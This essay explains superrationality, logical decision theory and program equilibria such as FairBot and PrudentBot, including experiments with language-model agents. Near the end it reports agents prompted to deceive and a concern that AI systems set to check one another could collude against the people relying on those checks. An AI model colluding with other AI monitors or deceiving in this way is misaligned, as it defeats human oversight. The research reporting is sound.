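To show that this involves no telepathy, Hofstadter imagines a schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California who each divide 507 by 13. If the girl first gets 49, then corrects it to 39, she should now believe that the boy wrote 39 too, though her correction has no effect on his paper. Similarly, a player who reasons her way to cooperation should conclude that the others have too, even if their answers are already in sealed envelopes.

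An orthodox game theorist can accept the first five steps and still reject the sixth. She agrees that rational players in a symmetric game will choose alike, and she expects them all to defect. When she compares her options, she holds the other players' moves fixed and finds that she does better by defecting. Hofstadter instead lets the other players' choices change with hers. He says that holding them fixed assumes that her logic has no connection with theirs, which contradicts the second and third premises. But those premises imply only that the players will in fact choose alike. The sixth step depends on what would have happened if one player had chosen differently, which the premises don't specify.

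The third premise is also open to doubt, because reasoning might not settle the matter. Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf, a mathematician who specialized in logic, called the game a paradox with no rational solution and said he would therefore defect. Hofstadter objected to the "therefore", but he had no proof that a solution exists.

### What Hofstadter's friends did

Hofstadter asked twenty friends by letter to each choose one move, C (cooperate) or D (defect), to use against all nineteen others. Two cooperators would get $3 each and two defectors $1 each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector would get $5 and the cooperator nothing. So everyone would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected, while a lone defector would get $95. Hofstadter told the players to make as much money for themselves as they could, without trying to beat the others, and to consult nobody.

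Fourteen defected and received $43 each, and six cooperated and received $15 each. Hofstadter had hoped that most would cooperate, and he thought even those who cooperated did so for the wrong reasons. One had tossed a coin, and another did not want an international journal to record him as a defector. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather be swindled than swindle someone else.

One defector, Scott Buresh, came close to Hofstadter's argument. He wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed that he was typical, and predicted six or seven cooperators. He then calculated that he would earn about three times as much by defecting. He had used his own mind to predict the others' choices, but he treated those choices as fixed when calculating what he would earn.

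The trial shows that clever people seldom find the superrational argument on their own. It does not test whether the argument is valid, and Hofstadter regretted not stressing in his letter that all the players were rational. It also does not show how much the friends' choices depended on one another. The first seven replies, five to two for defection, were a good guide to the final result, which Hofstadter took as a sign that people are alike inside. But twenty people who each had an independent 70% chance of defecting would usually produce a similar pattern.

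### The Platonia dilemma

Sometimes players who all do the same thing are certain to lose. In Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma, a trillionaire offers twenty rational people a billion dollars. Anyone who wants it must send a telegram, but the trillionaire pays only if exactly one arrives. The players cannot communicate or agree to share the prize. Nobody wins if they all send a telegram or if none of them does.

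Hofstadter's solution is for each player to roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if one chosen face comes up. If each player sends with probability *p*, the chance that exactly one telegram arrives is

20 × *p* × (1 − *p*)^19

This is largest when *p* is 1/20, where it equals 0.95^19, or about 37.7%. Each player then has about a 1.9% chance of winning the billion. With more players and correspondingly larger dice, the chance that somebody wins falls towards 1/*e*, just under 37%.

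This solution is not a Nash equilibrium. If the other nineteen players obey their dice, a player who sends a telegram regardless of her roll wins whenever none of them sends one, which raises her chance from 1.9% to 37.7%. Even a player who intends to obey the die will be tempted after a bad roll, since she cannot win without sending. Hofstadter replies that anyone who sends after a bad roll never really decided to obey the die. In terms of policies, his point is that if all twenty reason alike, the policy of sending regardless of the roll produces twenty telegrams and no prize, so each of them should prefer obeying the die.

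Hofstadter then invited his readers to enter a real lottery. The prize was $1,000,000 divided by the total number of entries, and a reader could claim any number of entries on one postcard. He guessed that 10,000 people would think seriously about it. He calculated that each of them should have rolled an imaginary die with 6,667 sides and entered once if the right face came up, for an expected prize of nearly $520,000. More than 2,000 postcards arrived. Readers claimed a single entry on 1,133 of them, but others claimed a million, a googolplex or numbers that take expertise in logic to define, and the prize shrank to practically nothing.

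### What logical decision theory assumes instead

LDT replaces Hofstadter's premise about all rational thinkers with a premise about the particular players, that their choices depend on the same algorithm. Two people could meet this condition by sharing an odd way of thinking, and being equally rational might not be enough if they use different methods. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld also prefers to argue from similarity, partly because in real life no authority announces that everyone in the game is rational.

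LDT also offers a reason for the step that the orthodox game theorist rejected. If the other player runs the same algorithm as the agent, she has a reason to treat his choice as changing with hers when she compares her options. This reason is only as good as LDT's account of logical counterfactuals, but it goes beyond the expectation that the two players will choose alike.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the reasoning with a Prisoner's Dilemma between an agent and her psychological twin. The two sit in separate rooms and know that they reason the same way from the same considerations. The table gives the agent's payoffs.

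| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An agent who follows CDT defects because defecting earns her an extra $1,000 whatever her twin does. Her twin defects too, and they get $1,000 each. An agent who follows FDT considers which choice the reasoning she shares with her twin should lead to. She gets $1,000,000 if it leads to cooperation and $1,000 if it leads to defection, so she cooperates. She ignores the $1,001,000 she would get by defecting while her twin cooperated, because their shared algorithm would have to give two different answers to the same question.

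A defender of CDT can argue, much as two-boxers do in Newcomb's problem, that the twins who cooperate do well only because each has a partner who gives up $1,000 for nothing. Two-boxers also complain that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people, but that complaint is harder to make about the twins, because nobody is studying them or rewarding a way of thinking. What each twin receives depends only on what the two of them do.

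### How much likeness is enough

Suppose now that the agent is unsure about the other player. With probability *q* he runs her algorithm and will do whatever she does. Otherwise he chooses independently of her, and cooperates with some probability *r*. At the twins' payoffs, her expected earnings are

- from cooperating: 1,000,000*q* + (1 − *q*) × 1,000,000*r*
- from defecting: 1,000*q* + (1 − *q*) × (1,000,000*r* + 1,000)

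The second line simplifies to 1,000 + (1 − *q*) × 1,000,000*r*. Subtracting it from the first cancels the terms containing *r* and leaves 1,000,000*q* − 1,000. Cooperating therefore has the higher expected payoff whenever *q*, the chance that the other player shares her algorithm, is above 0.001, however likely he is to cooperate if he doesn't share it.

The threshold is low because mutual cooperation is worth much more than mutual defection, and defecting adds little. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* makes the same point without a calculation, using a game in which mutual cooperation has a payoff of 100. With other payoffs, the agents must be much more alike for cooperation to be the better choice.

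| Game | Both cooperate | Both defect | Lone defector | Lone cooperator | Cooperation pays when *q* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twins | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,001,000 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Arbital's example | 100 | 1 | 101 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Hofstadter's letter, one pair | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 1/3 to 1/2, depending on *r* |
| The two bank robbers | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1/2 |

With ordinary textbook payoffs, the two robbers should cooperate only if each thinks the other is more likely than not to share his reasoning.

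Each of Hofstadter's friends played against nineteen people at once, so each had to ask how many of them reasoned the same way. The pseudonymous writer gwern brought the columns to LessWrong in *Hofstadter's Superrationality* (2012), and a commenter called orthonormal explained how to answer the letter. A player should estimate how many participants reason as she does, treat her choice as the choice of that block, and take everyone else's moves as given. Suppose the block has *k* members, including her, and *c* of the other players will cooperate anyway. She earns 3(*k* − 1) + 3*c* if the block cooperates and (*k* − 1) + 5*c* + (20 − *k* − *c*) if it defects, so cooperation is better when *k* is greater than (22 + *c*)/3. The block needs at least eight members if nobody outside it cooperates, and eleven if everybody outside it does. Since hardly any of Hofstadter's friends reasoned this way,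 orthonormal concluded that the right move in 1983 was to defect.

These calculations assume that two agents either reason alike or do not. Two real people might weigh the same considerations for a while and then disagree about the last one, and it is unclear what value of *q* describes them. According to Arbital, nobody has yet formally analysed the Prisoner's Dilemma with probabilistic beliefs in LDT. The arithmetic behind the threshold of 0.001 is reliable, but the theory gives an agent no way to find out whether *q* exceeds it for a given stranger.

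### Voting with a like-minded group

In a large election, an agent may well belong to a sizeable group that reasons alike, even if she cannot name another member. For this reason, Arbital describes voting as one of the most plausible real applications of LDT. Suppose a million people vote and the result is worth a billion dollars. If the winning side is ahead by three votes, CDT implies that no single vote achieved anything. A follower of LDT might instead say that she and 50,000 people like her voted for the same reasons, that the margin was only 3%, and that together they produced the billion dollars.

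These judgments are made after the count, but a voter has to decide before it. Suppose one vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the election, voting takes $20 worth of her time, and she would gain $5,000 if her side won. Her expected gain from her vote alone is half a cent. If she chooses for a group of 50,000, and all the close margins are about equally likely, the group has roughly a 5% chance of deciding the result. Her expected gain is then $250, so she should vote according to LDT and stay at home according to CDT.

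Under both CDT and LDT, a voter who cares about everyone's gains and costs has a good reason to vote in an election like this. Her single vote is worth a billion dollars times one in a million, or $1,000, which is fifty times its cost. The group's votes are worth $50 million and cost $1 million, which is the same ratio. LDT makes a difference for people who count only their own stake, and in elections where a margin of one vote is almost impossible but a margin of tens of thousands is likely.

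The group must also want the same result, as Arbital specifies. If the other candidate's supporters use the same reasoning to decide whether to vote, the agent has to assume that they vote when she does. With equal numbers on each side, the extra votes cancel and everyone has lost $20. She therefore needs to know how many people share both her reasoning and her politics, and no one has measured that number.

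### Doubt, and the temptation to reason last

Two agents who follow LDT can still defect against each other. Suppose Ann knows that Bob follows LDT, but Bob thinks Ann is an ordinary game theorist. Bob then believes that her choice does not depend on his, so he defects, and Ann gets nothing if she cooperates. Each needs to know that the other follows LDT, and to know that the other knows this, which is why Hofstadter's second premise keeps adding further levels of knowledge.

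Small doubts can grow as players think about them. In Wolf's game, twenty people sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who pushes the button gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anybody does, those who refrained get nothing. Refraining is worthwhile only if there is more than a one-in-ten chance that all nineteen others refrain. If they act independently, each of them must be about 89% likely to refrain. A player who wavers slightly will realize that the others are probably wavering too, and that they have noticed the same thing about her. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt" and points out that quick thinkers may fall into it sooner than slow ones. Similarity usually makes cooperation possible, but here it gives each player a reason to think that everyone else shares her doubts.

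Players who reason alike gain nothing by thinking one step further than the others, because they will all take the same step. Once a player is convinced that people like her will cooperate, she may notice that she could defect and collect the bonus. Oesterheld imagines a player named Dennis who decides that the rational policy is to cooperate unless one's name is Dennis. The others have no reason to adopt a rule that favours Dennis. If they reason as he does, Dana will make an exception for Dana, and soon everyone will defect.

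This reply works against a true twin, but it fails against someone who stopped thinking earlier. If the other player has decided to cooperate and would never have considered the extra step, his choice does not depend on whether she takes it, so she should defect even under LDT. Cooperation between people who reason only roughly alike therefore requires that neither believes she is a step ahead. Hofstadter's lottery gives reason to doubt that people will meet this condition, since he suspected that nearly everyone who claimed more than a million entries expected to be the only one who did.

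### Cooperation with distant agents

Oesterheld accepts that the correlations between people on Earth are usually too weak for superrationality to matter much. He writes that even if he received a letter like Hofstadter's, he would not think his choice settled the others' choices with near certainty. We usually know other things about people that predict their behaviour better than our own choice does. But he argues that weak correlations could matter a great deal if there were enough of them.

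His version of Hofstadter's game shows why. Each of twenty players can either give every other player $2 or take $5 for herself. Giving is worthwhile if it goes with more than two and a half additional givers on average, which requires a fairly strong link between her choice and those of the other nineteen. But physics suggests that the universe may be large enough to contain an enormous number of thinking beings, including many who reason about such problems much as we do. If an agent's cooperation made each of a billion such beings 1% more likely to cooperate, she could expect ten million additional cooperators.

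Cooperating with distant agents who reason alike would mean giving some weight to what they value. Oesterheld imagines an agent who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. She can either reduce suffering slightly further, which she values at 1, or build a flourishing society that distant agents with other values would value at 100. Elsewhere, an agent who cares mainly about art may be able to relieve a great deal of suffering while giving up little of her own work. If the two reason alike, each does better when both help the other, although neither will ever learn what the other did.

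Oesterheld argues that a large group cannot be full of agents who do the opposite of one another, because two agents who each do the opposite of a third do the same as each other. This is a reply to the worry that some distant agents do the opposite of what we do, so that our generosity makes them less generous. With cooperation scored as 1 and defection as 0, the average covariance between pairs in a group of *n* agents can be as high as 1/4 but no lower than −1/(4(*n* − 1)), which is practically zero when *n* is large.

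The argument still requires that the distant agents exist, that they care about what happens here, and that we can guess what they value. The 1% is only an illustration. A billion agents with no link to us add nothing to the argument, and we could not learn from any observation how strong the link is. LDT also requires that the distant agent's choice depend on the same algorithm as ours, not just correlate with ours. Humans and creatures with a different evolutionary history might share that algorithm if they reduced the problem to the same simple form, but this is a conjecture about how minds in general reason.

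### Other routes to cooperation

EDT also recommends cooperating with a twin, because one's own cooperation is evidence that she will cooperate too. At the twins' payoffs, EDT recommends cooperating if doing so raises the probability that the other player cooperates by more than 0.001. This threshold is the same as before, but EDT counts correlations of any kind. Suppose something in the water makes the people of one town more inclined to cooperate, without affecting how they reason. EDT can treat a resident's cooperation as evidence that her neighbour will cooperate, while LDT treats the water like the smoking lesion and recommends that she defect.

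The theories also respond differently to information. In another of Oesterheld's stories, a player hands in a postcard marked C, and a postal worker whose predictions are almost never wrong tells her that eighteen of the other nineteen players will defect. She now learns almost nothing new about their choices from her own, so EDT recommends that she switch to defecting. The postal worker has told everyone something similar, and nearly all of them have switched too. They would have defected even if he had told them that everyone else was cooperating. An updateless agent avoids this by following the policy that would have been best before she heard the prediction. If all the players cooperate whatever the postal worker says, he will have no defections to predict.

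Oesterheld used this feature of evidence in the comments on gwern's post to answer orthonormal, who had argued that cooperation makes more sense now than in 1983 because more people know the argument. Someone who received the letter in 1983 had never seen such a game, so her own choice was her best evidence about the others and gave her a strong reason to cooperate. Today she could look up how people behave, so she would learn less from her own choice. Oesterheld's reply concerns how much a player learns this way. Under LDT, what matters is how many people's choices depend on the reasoning behind hers, which is the question orthonormal was addressing.

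Economists and philosophers have developed a different approach, known as team reasoning, partly in response to a game called Hi-Lo. Two players each pick High or Low without communicating and receive the following payoffs.

| | Player 2 picks High | Player 2 picks Low |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 picks High | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 picks Low | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Almost everyone sees that both should pick High, but standard game theory has trouble explaining why. Both picking Low is also a Nash equilibrium, since a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. A player should pick High if she thinks the other is more than one-third likely to do so, but his choice depends in the same way on what he expects from her. The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden, who developed team reasoning, proposed that the players ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" Each finds the best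 combination of moves for the pair and then plays her part in it. In Hi-Lo that means picking High, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma it means cooperating, if mutual cooperation is best for the pair.

An LDT agent facing her twin also picks High, because they run the same algorithm and each gets 2 if both pick High and 1 if both pick Low. But she is still pursuing her own payoff, whereas a team reasoner adopts the pair's goal. Team reasoning therefore does not require the players to be alike, and it can assign them different roles. Each must, however, see herself as a member of the team and trust that the other does too. Team reasoning does not by itself give a selfish player in a Prisoner's Dilemma a self-interested reason to see herself this way. LDT gives her a self-interested reason to cooperate, but only when the other player's choice depends on the same reasoning as hers.

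The philosopher David Gauthier also tried to give selfish agents a reason to cooperate. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer always does what is best for herself given what others do. A constrained maximizer cooperates with people she expects to cooperate in return and defects against the rest. Gauthier argued that a self-interested person would choose to be a constrained maximizer if other people could read her disposition fairly well, because they would then include her in beneficial arrangements from which they would exclude a straightforward maximizer.

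How well agents must read each other's dispositions depends on the payoffs. In the bank robbers' game, let *m* be the share of people who are constrained maximizers. Two constrained maximizers recognize each other and cooperate with probability *c*. A straightforward maximizer fools a constrained one with probability *e*. In all other meetings, both players defect and get 1. On average, a constrained maximizer earns 1 + *mc* − (1 − *m*)*e*, and a straightforward one earns 1 + 2*me*. The constrained maximizer earns more when *c*/*e* is greater than 1 + 1/*m*. If half the population is constrained, constrained maximizers must therefore be more than three times as likely to recognize one another as to be fooled by a straightforward maximizer.

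Gauthier's agents therefore need some visible sign of character, such as a face or a record of past behaviour, whereas the twins can match each other without observing each other. A constrained maximizer cooperates with people who cooperate with everyone, since she expects them to cooperate, but an LDT agent defects against them if their cooperation does not depend on hers and nobody else is predicting her. Critics of Gauthier have long objected that a cooperative disposition may benefit an agent even though acting on it is not rational once the other person has cooperated. LDT tries to avoid this objection by applying one standard to both the disposition and the act, so that the agent does whatever the best policy prescribes.

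## Cooperating with agents whose code can be read

Gauthier's agents have to judge one another's dispositions from faces and reputations, but a computer program's disposition is written in its source code, which another program can read. Economists and computer scientists have used this to study a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player submits a program that takes the other program's source code as input and outputs either "cooperate" or "defect". As with the two bank robbers, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

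In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a combination of programs, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only her own program. This is an ordinary Nash equilibrium in which the players choose programs instead of moves. It allows new outcomes because a player who changes her program may also change what the other program does after reading it.

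### Recognizing a copy

The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Two economists, J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee, each described such a program in the 1980s, and Tennenholtz showed that two copies of it form a program equilibrium. The copies cooperate, and each player earns 2. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects, so she earns at most 1.

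*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot and points out that it is brittle. If one programmer adds a comment to the code, or writes the same program in another language, the two versions defect against each other. A population of such programs would split into cliques that never cooperate with outsiders. A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of other programs to accept, but she would have to work out herself which programs deserve cooperation.

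### FairBot

A more flexible program would check what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. It could run the opponent's program with its own code as the input, cooperate if the simulated opponent cooperates, and otherwise defect. This works against a program that always makes the same move. Against a copy of itself, though, each program simulates the other, which starts another simulation in turn, and neither ever outputs a move.

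FairBot avoids the loop by searching for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also describe programs and proofs by coding them as numbers. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only truths, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates.

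Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, though this is hard to guess. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. It is natural to think that each program will wait for the other to go first, and that both will defect. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) reports that he put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them got it wrong at first, as he had himself.

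### Löb's theorem and the proof of cooperation

The proof relies on Löb's theorem, by which a system that can prove "if *p* has a proof, then *p* is true" can also prove *p*. Critch illustrates this with the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture. Suppose the hypothesis is false, but a system can prove "if the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, then it is true". By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove the false hypothesis itself. So if a statement is false, a system that proves only truths cannot prove even that the statement is true if it has a proof.

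The theorem led an agent to reject a $10 note through a spurious proof, but it makes two FairBots cooperate, even if different people wrote them in different ways. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. If A has a proof, then B is true, because the second FairBot cooperates when it can prove that the first does. In the same way, if B has a proof, then A is true.
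2. So if A and B both have proofs, A and B are both true.
3. If the combined statement "A and B" has a proof, then A has a proof and B has a proof.
4. So if "A and B" has a proof, "A and B" is true.
5. Peano arithmetic can prove step 4, because the reasoning uses only the two programs' code and elementary facts about proofs.
6. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can therefore prove "A and B".

Each FairBot finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, so both cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev, who first proved it in an unpublished draft. The argument depends only on the rule each program follows, so it also works for FairBots written in different programming languages. The FairBots can even search for proofs in different systems, if those systems have enough in common to support the argument.

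FairBot's success depends on which move requires a proof. A program could instead defect if it can prove that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperate. Two copies of this program defect against each other, even though it sounds more trusting than FairBot. The proof uses the same six steps, with "defects" in place of "cooperates".

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) solves the open problem of what happens when this trusting program meets FairBot. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other, and turns every proof about them into an equally long proof of the swapped statement. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves. Since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, it must be the one that defects, while the trusting program cooperates.

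### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and gets 2 when it could have had 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a mistake, since many things that make no choices can be described as cooperators. Their example is someone with a cold who would rather stay at home than infect his friends. The virus could be said to "cooperate" by not mutating into something that would put him in hospital, but he has no obligation to go out and spread it in return.

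Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if its opponent passes two checks:

- Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- A slightly stronger system proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

PrudentBot is as safe from exploitation as FairBot, because of the first check. It makes the following moves.

| Opponent | PrudentBot's move | Opponent's move | Payoffs (PrudentBot first) |
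|---|---|---|---|
| PrudentBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | 2, 2 |
| FairBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | 2, 2 |
| CooperateBot | Defect | Cooperate | 3, 0 |
| DefectBot | Defect | Defect | 1, 1 |

CooperateBot fails the second check because it cooperates even with DefectBot. DefectBot passes the second check but fails the first. FairBot and PrudentBot both pass the second check, and Löb's theorem then gives mutual cooperation between PrudentBot and either of them, much as it does between two FairBots.

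PrudentBot's second check needs a stronger system than Peano arithmetic because it involves showing that a proof search fails. FairBot defects against DefectBot only if there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates. Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so the second check adds that consistency as an axiom.

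Barasz and colleagues also show that PrudentBot needs to check how its opponent plays against a third party. Their theorem covers programs whose moves depend only on what is provable about their opponents' moves. If such a program checks only how its opponent would play against it, and provably cooperates with FairBot, it must also cooperate with CooperateBot. It cannot distinguish the two opponents, since both provably cooperate with it.

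### How these programs relate to logical decision theory

FairBot and PrudentBot follow fixed rules that don't mention payoffs. A proof-based LDT agent compares the payoffs it can prove for its possible outputs. Suppose it faces FairBot. If the agent's program outputs "cooperate", a record of the program running is a proof that it does, so FairBot will cooperate and the agent will get 2. If it outputs "defect", FairBot will find no proof of cooperation, assuming Peano arithmetic is consistent, and the agent will get 1. The agent should therefore cooperate. Against CooperateBot, it gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting, so it should defect.

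PrudentBot makes the same moves. According to Arbital, it later turned out to be a special case of proof-based decision theory. This connects PrudentBot's fixed rule to LDT, but proof-based decision theory still has to avoid spurious proofs about the outputs it does not give.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes another program, CIMCIC, that is closer to LDT in form. It cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. Two copies of CIMCIC cooperate and form a program equilibrium. Like an LDT agent, CIMCIC tests whether its opponent's move goes with its own, but it uses the "if" of ordinary logic, which makes spurious proofs possible.

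Duclaux and colleagues study a similar program, which defects if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's defection. They show that it defects against every opponent, provided that it can search long enough proofs. An earlier paper by Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell had claimed that it would cooperate with CooperateBot. The argument doesn't depend on how the opponent behaves. Suppose the program had a proof that it defects. Then "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" would follow because its first half is false, and the program would defect. So if "this program defects" has a proof, it is true, and by Löb's theorem it does have a proof.

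### Proofs of limited length

The FairBot of 2014 is an idealization, since no real program can check every possible proof. Critch therefore studied a FairBot that checks only proofs of up to *k* characters and defects if it finds none. This limit might seem to prevent cooperation, because each program would apparently need a proof that the other will find a proof that the first will find a proof, and so on.

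Critch showed that it does not, by proving a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Roughly, suppose a system can prove, for every *k*, that a certain statement about *k* is true if it has a proof within a length limit that grows fast enough with *k*. The system can then prove the statement for every *k* above some threshold. Two FairBots with high enough limits therefore cooperate, even if their limits differ. The result extends to any two programs that cooperate whenever they find a short enough proof that their opponent does, with some extra length allowed for opponents with long code.

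Critch's theorem assumes that certain proofs can be written efficiently in the proof system. Duclaux and colleagues specified a particular system and used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm that two FairBots cooperate in it. They did not run the FairBots, because the search for proofs would take far too long. They also did not calculate how high the limits have to be.

They also found that PrudentBot is harder to adapt. Their version applies the same limit *k* to both checks. To cooperate with FairBot, it needs a proof of at most *k* characters that FairBot's search, also limited to *k* characters, fails against DefectBot. Nobody knows whether such a short proof exists. If it does, PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot; otherwise, the two defect against each other. The same question is open for PrudentBot's play against itself. Barasz and colleagues had expected their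 results to hold for bounded programs with suitable limits, and a higher limit for the second check might be enough. So far, though, the cooperation in the table has been established only for the idealized PrudentBot.

### Simulations that stop

Proof search also helps little against a program whose behaviour is hard to prove anything about, such as a large neural network. In 2019 Oesterheld proposed a way to make simulation work instead. His program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the simulated move.

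When two such programs meet, one simulates the other, which may simulate the first, and so on, until at some point a program cooperates immediately. Every program further up the chain copies that move, so both players cooperate. If ε is 1%, each player needs about 99 simulations on average. However, a program that always defects can exploit this program 1% of the time. The defector earns 1 + 2ε on average, or 1.02, which is still much less than the 2 it would get by cooperating.

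With three players, each program has two opponents to simulate. Each simulation then leads to 2 − 2ε more on average, so when ε is small the process may never end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by giving the programs a sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to determine how many earlier steps to simulate, and passes a shortened sequence to the programs it simulates, so they have fewer steps to simulate. A program with no earlier steps moves immediately. The programs therefore act out an imaginary repeated game, in which they can identify and punish the first to defect.

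Cooper and colleagues compare what these programs can achieve with Tennenholtz's theorem on program equilibria in general. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff that the others can hold her to when she responds as well as she can. Tennenholtz showed that a set of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if the players could produce it by choosing their strategies independently and each player gets at least her minimax payoff. If the simulating programs all receive the same random numbers, they can support every such outcome in which each player gets strictly more than her minimax payoff. They can also support outcomes that require the players to randomize together.

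Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared random numbers, no simulating programs can support everything in Tennenholtz's theorem. In one of their examples, three pirates get 10 gold pieces each if they all cooperate. A pirate who cheats alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing, but if two pirates hire a lawyer, all three get 9. Suppose the first pirate's program cheats at random three-quarters of the time. The other two programs run separate simulations, so each detects the cheating only three-quarters of the time, and they both hire the lawyer in only 9/16 of cases. The cheat then averages 10.75 gold pieces. If the other two respond by cheating instead, he still averages about 10.66. Both averages are more than he gets by cooperating, so these programs cannot sustain cooperation among all three pirates.

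This problem does not arise in the bank robbers' game. In that game, a player gets 1 for defecting plus 2 if the other player cooperates, so her payoff is the sum of one contribution from each move. In such games, even without shared randomness, the simulating programs can support any outcome that the players could reach independently and that gives each more than her minimax payoff.

### Experiments with language models

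A language model can try to predict what a program will do without proving anything or running it. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested this on 239 human-written strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models read each strategy's code and predicted whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time when the code had no comments or informative class names, and 84% when every name was scrambled. Mistral Small, a weaker model, scored 40% on the original code, but 80% when prompted to reason step by step.

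In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents running the language model Kimi K2 write programs that received their opponent's code as input. Each match was ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, after which each agent could read the other's program and rewrite its own. The agents played ten matches, and the researchers repeated the whole process ten times. They told some agents to maximize their payoff, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents did not substantially outperform their opponents. When the researchers modelled a population in which the more successful types spread, both the cooperative and the deceptive type could persist in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a second game, where agents collected coins on a grid, the plain payoff maximizers took over.

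This is weak evidence about program equilibrium, because the programs had another way to sustain cooperation. In a ten-round match, a program can reward or punish its opponent's earlier moves without reading any code, and the agents came to rely on this method. Their programs used the opponent's code most in the first match and much less later. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents moved towards variants of tit for tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move. A one-shot game would better test whether they could cooperate by reading code alone.

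Duclaux and colleagues studied the one-shot game using eight fixed programs, including FairBot, instead of language models. They varied how much each program knew about which of the eight it faced. A program cooperated if it assigned a high enough probability to its opponent being one it would cooperate with if it knew the opponent's identity. When the required probability was 0.8 and the clues concerned the opponent's behaviour, removing 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent left mutual defection as the only equilibrium outcome. Removing 48% made full cooperation an equilibrium, and every simulated population in which successful programs spread then reached it. When the programs required certainty, they cooperated fully only if they could identify the opponent exactly.

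The figures depend on the choice of programs and on an assumption about proof length, which remains an open question. But they suggest that partial knowledge of an opponent can be enough for cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues see this as a possible danger, because AI systems assigned to check one another might cooperate against the people relying on those checks.

### Many equilibria, and no best program

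Two programs that always defect are also a program equilibrium, since a player who replaces her program still faces defection. Tennenholtz's theorem also allows unequal outcomes. In the bank robbers' game, suppose player 1 always cooperates and player 2 defects half the time. Player 1 then gets 1 on average, no more than under mutual defection, while player 2 gets 2.5. Each can submit a program that plays its part if the other program is the expected one, and otherwise defects. Player 1 cannot gain by changing her program, because player 2's program would then defect and she would get at most 1. Players who can read each other's code still have to settle on one of these equilibria, which becomes a bargaining problem when they want different ones.

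Duclaux and colleagues studied eight programs with full access to their opponent's code and also found equilibria with full cooperation, partial cooperation and universal defection. FairBot was the only program that appeared in every fully cooperative equilibrium. All simulated populations of these eight programs ended up cooperating fully, but a few populations did not when the list grew to ten programs. Cooperation may therefore be likely where successful programs spread, but this does not help a player who must choose a program once, without knowing what the other player will submit.

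No program does best against every opponent, because for any program, someone could write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with all others. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets 2 against TrollBot, while PrudentBot gets 1. They doubt that anything like TrollBot would arise naturally, but they have no formal definition of a natural opponent under which PrudentBot would be the best program. On whether their results imply that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, they answer "no, not yet", citing the unrealistic exchange of code and the length of the computations.

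The existence of cooperative program equilibria also does not favour LDT over CDT. If player 2 has submitted FairBot, player 1 gets 2 by submitting FairBot and 1 by submitting DefectBot. Her choice of program causes player 2's program to cooperate or defect, so a CDT agent would submit FairBot too.

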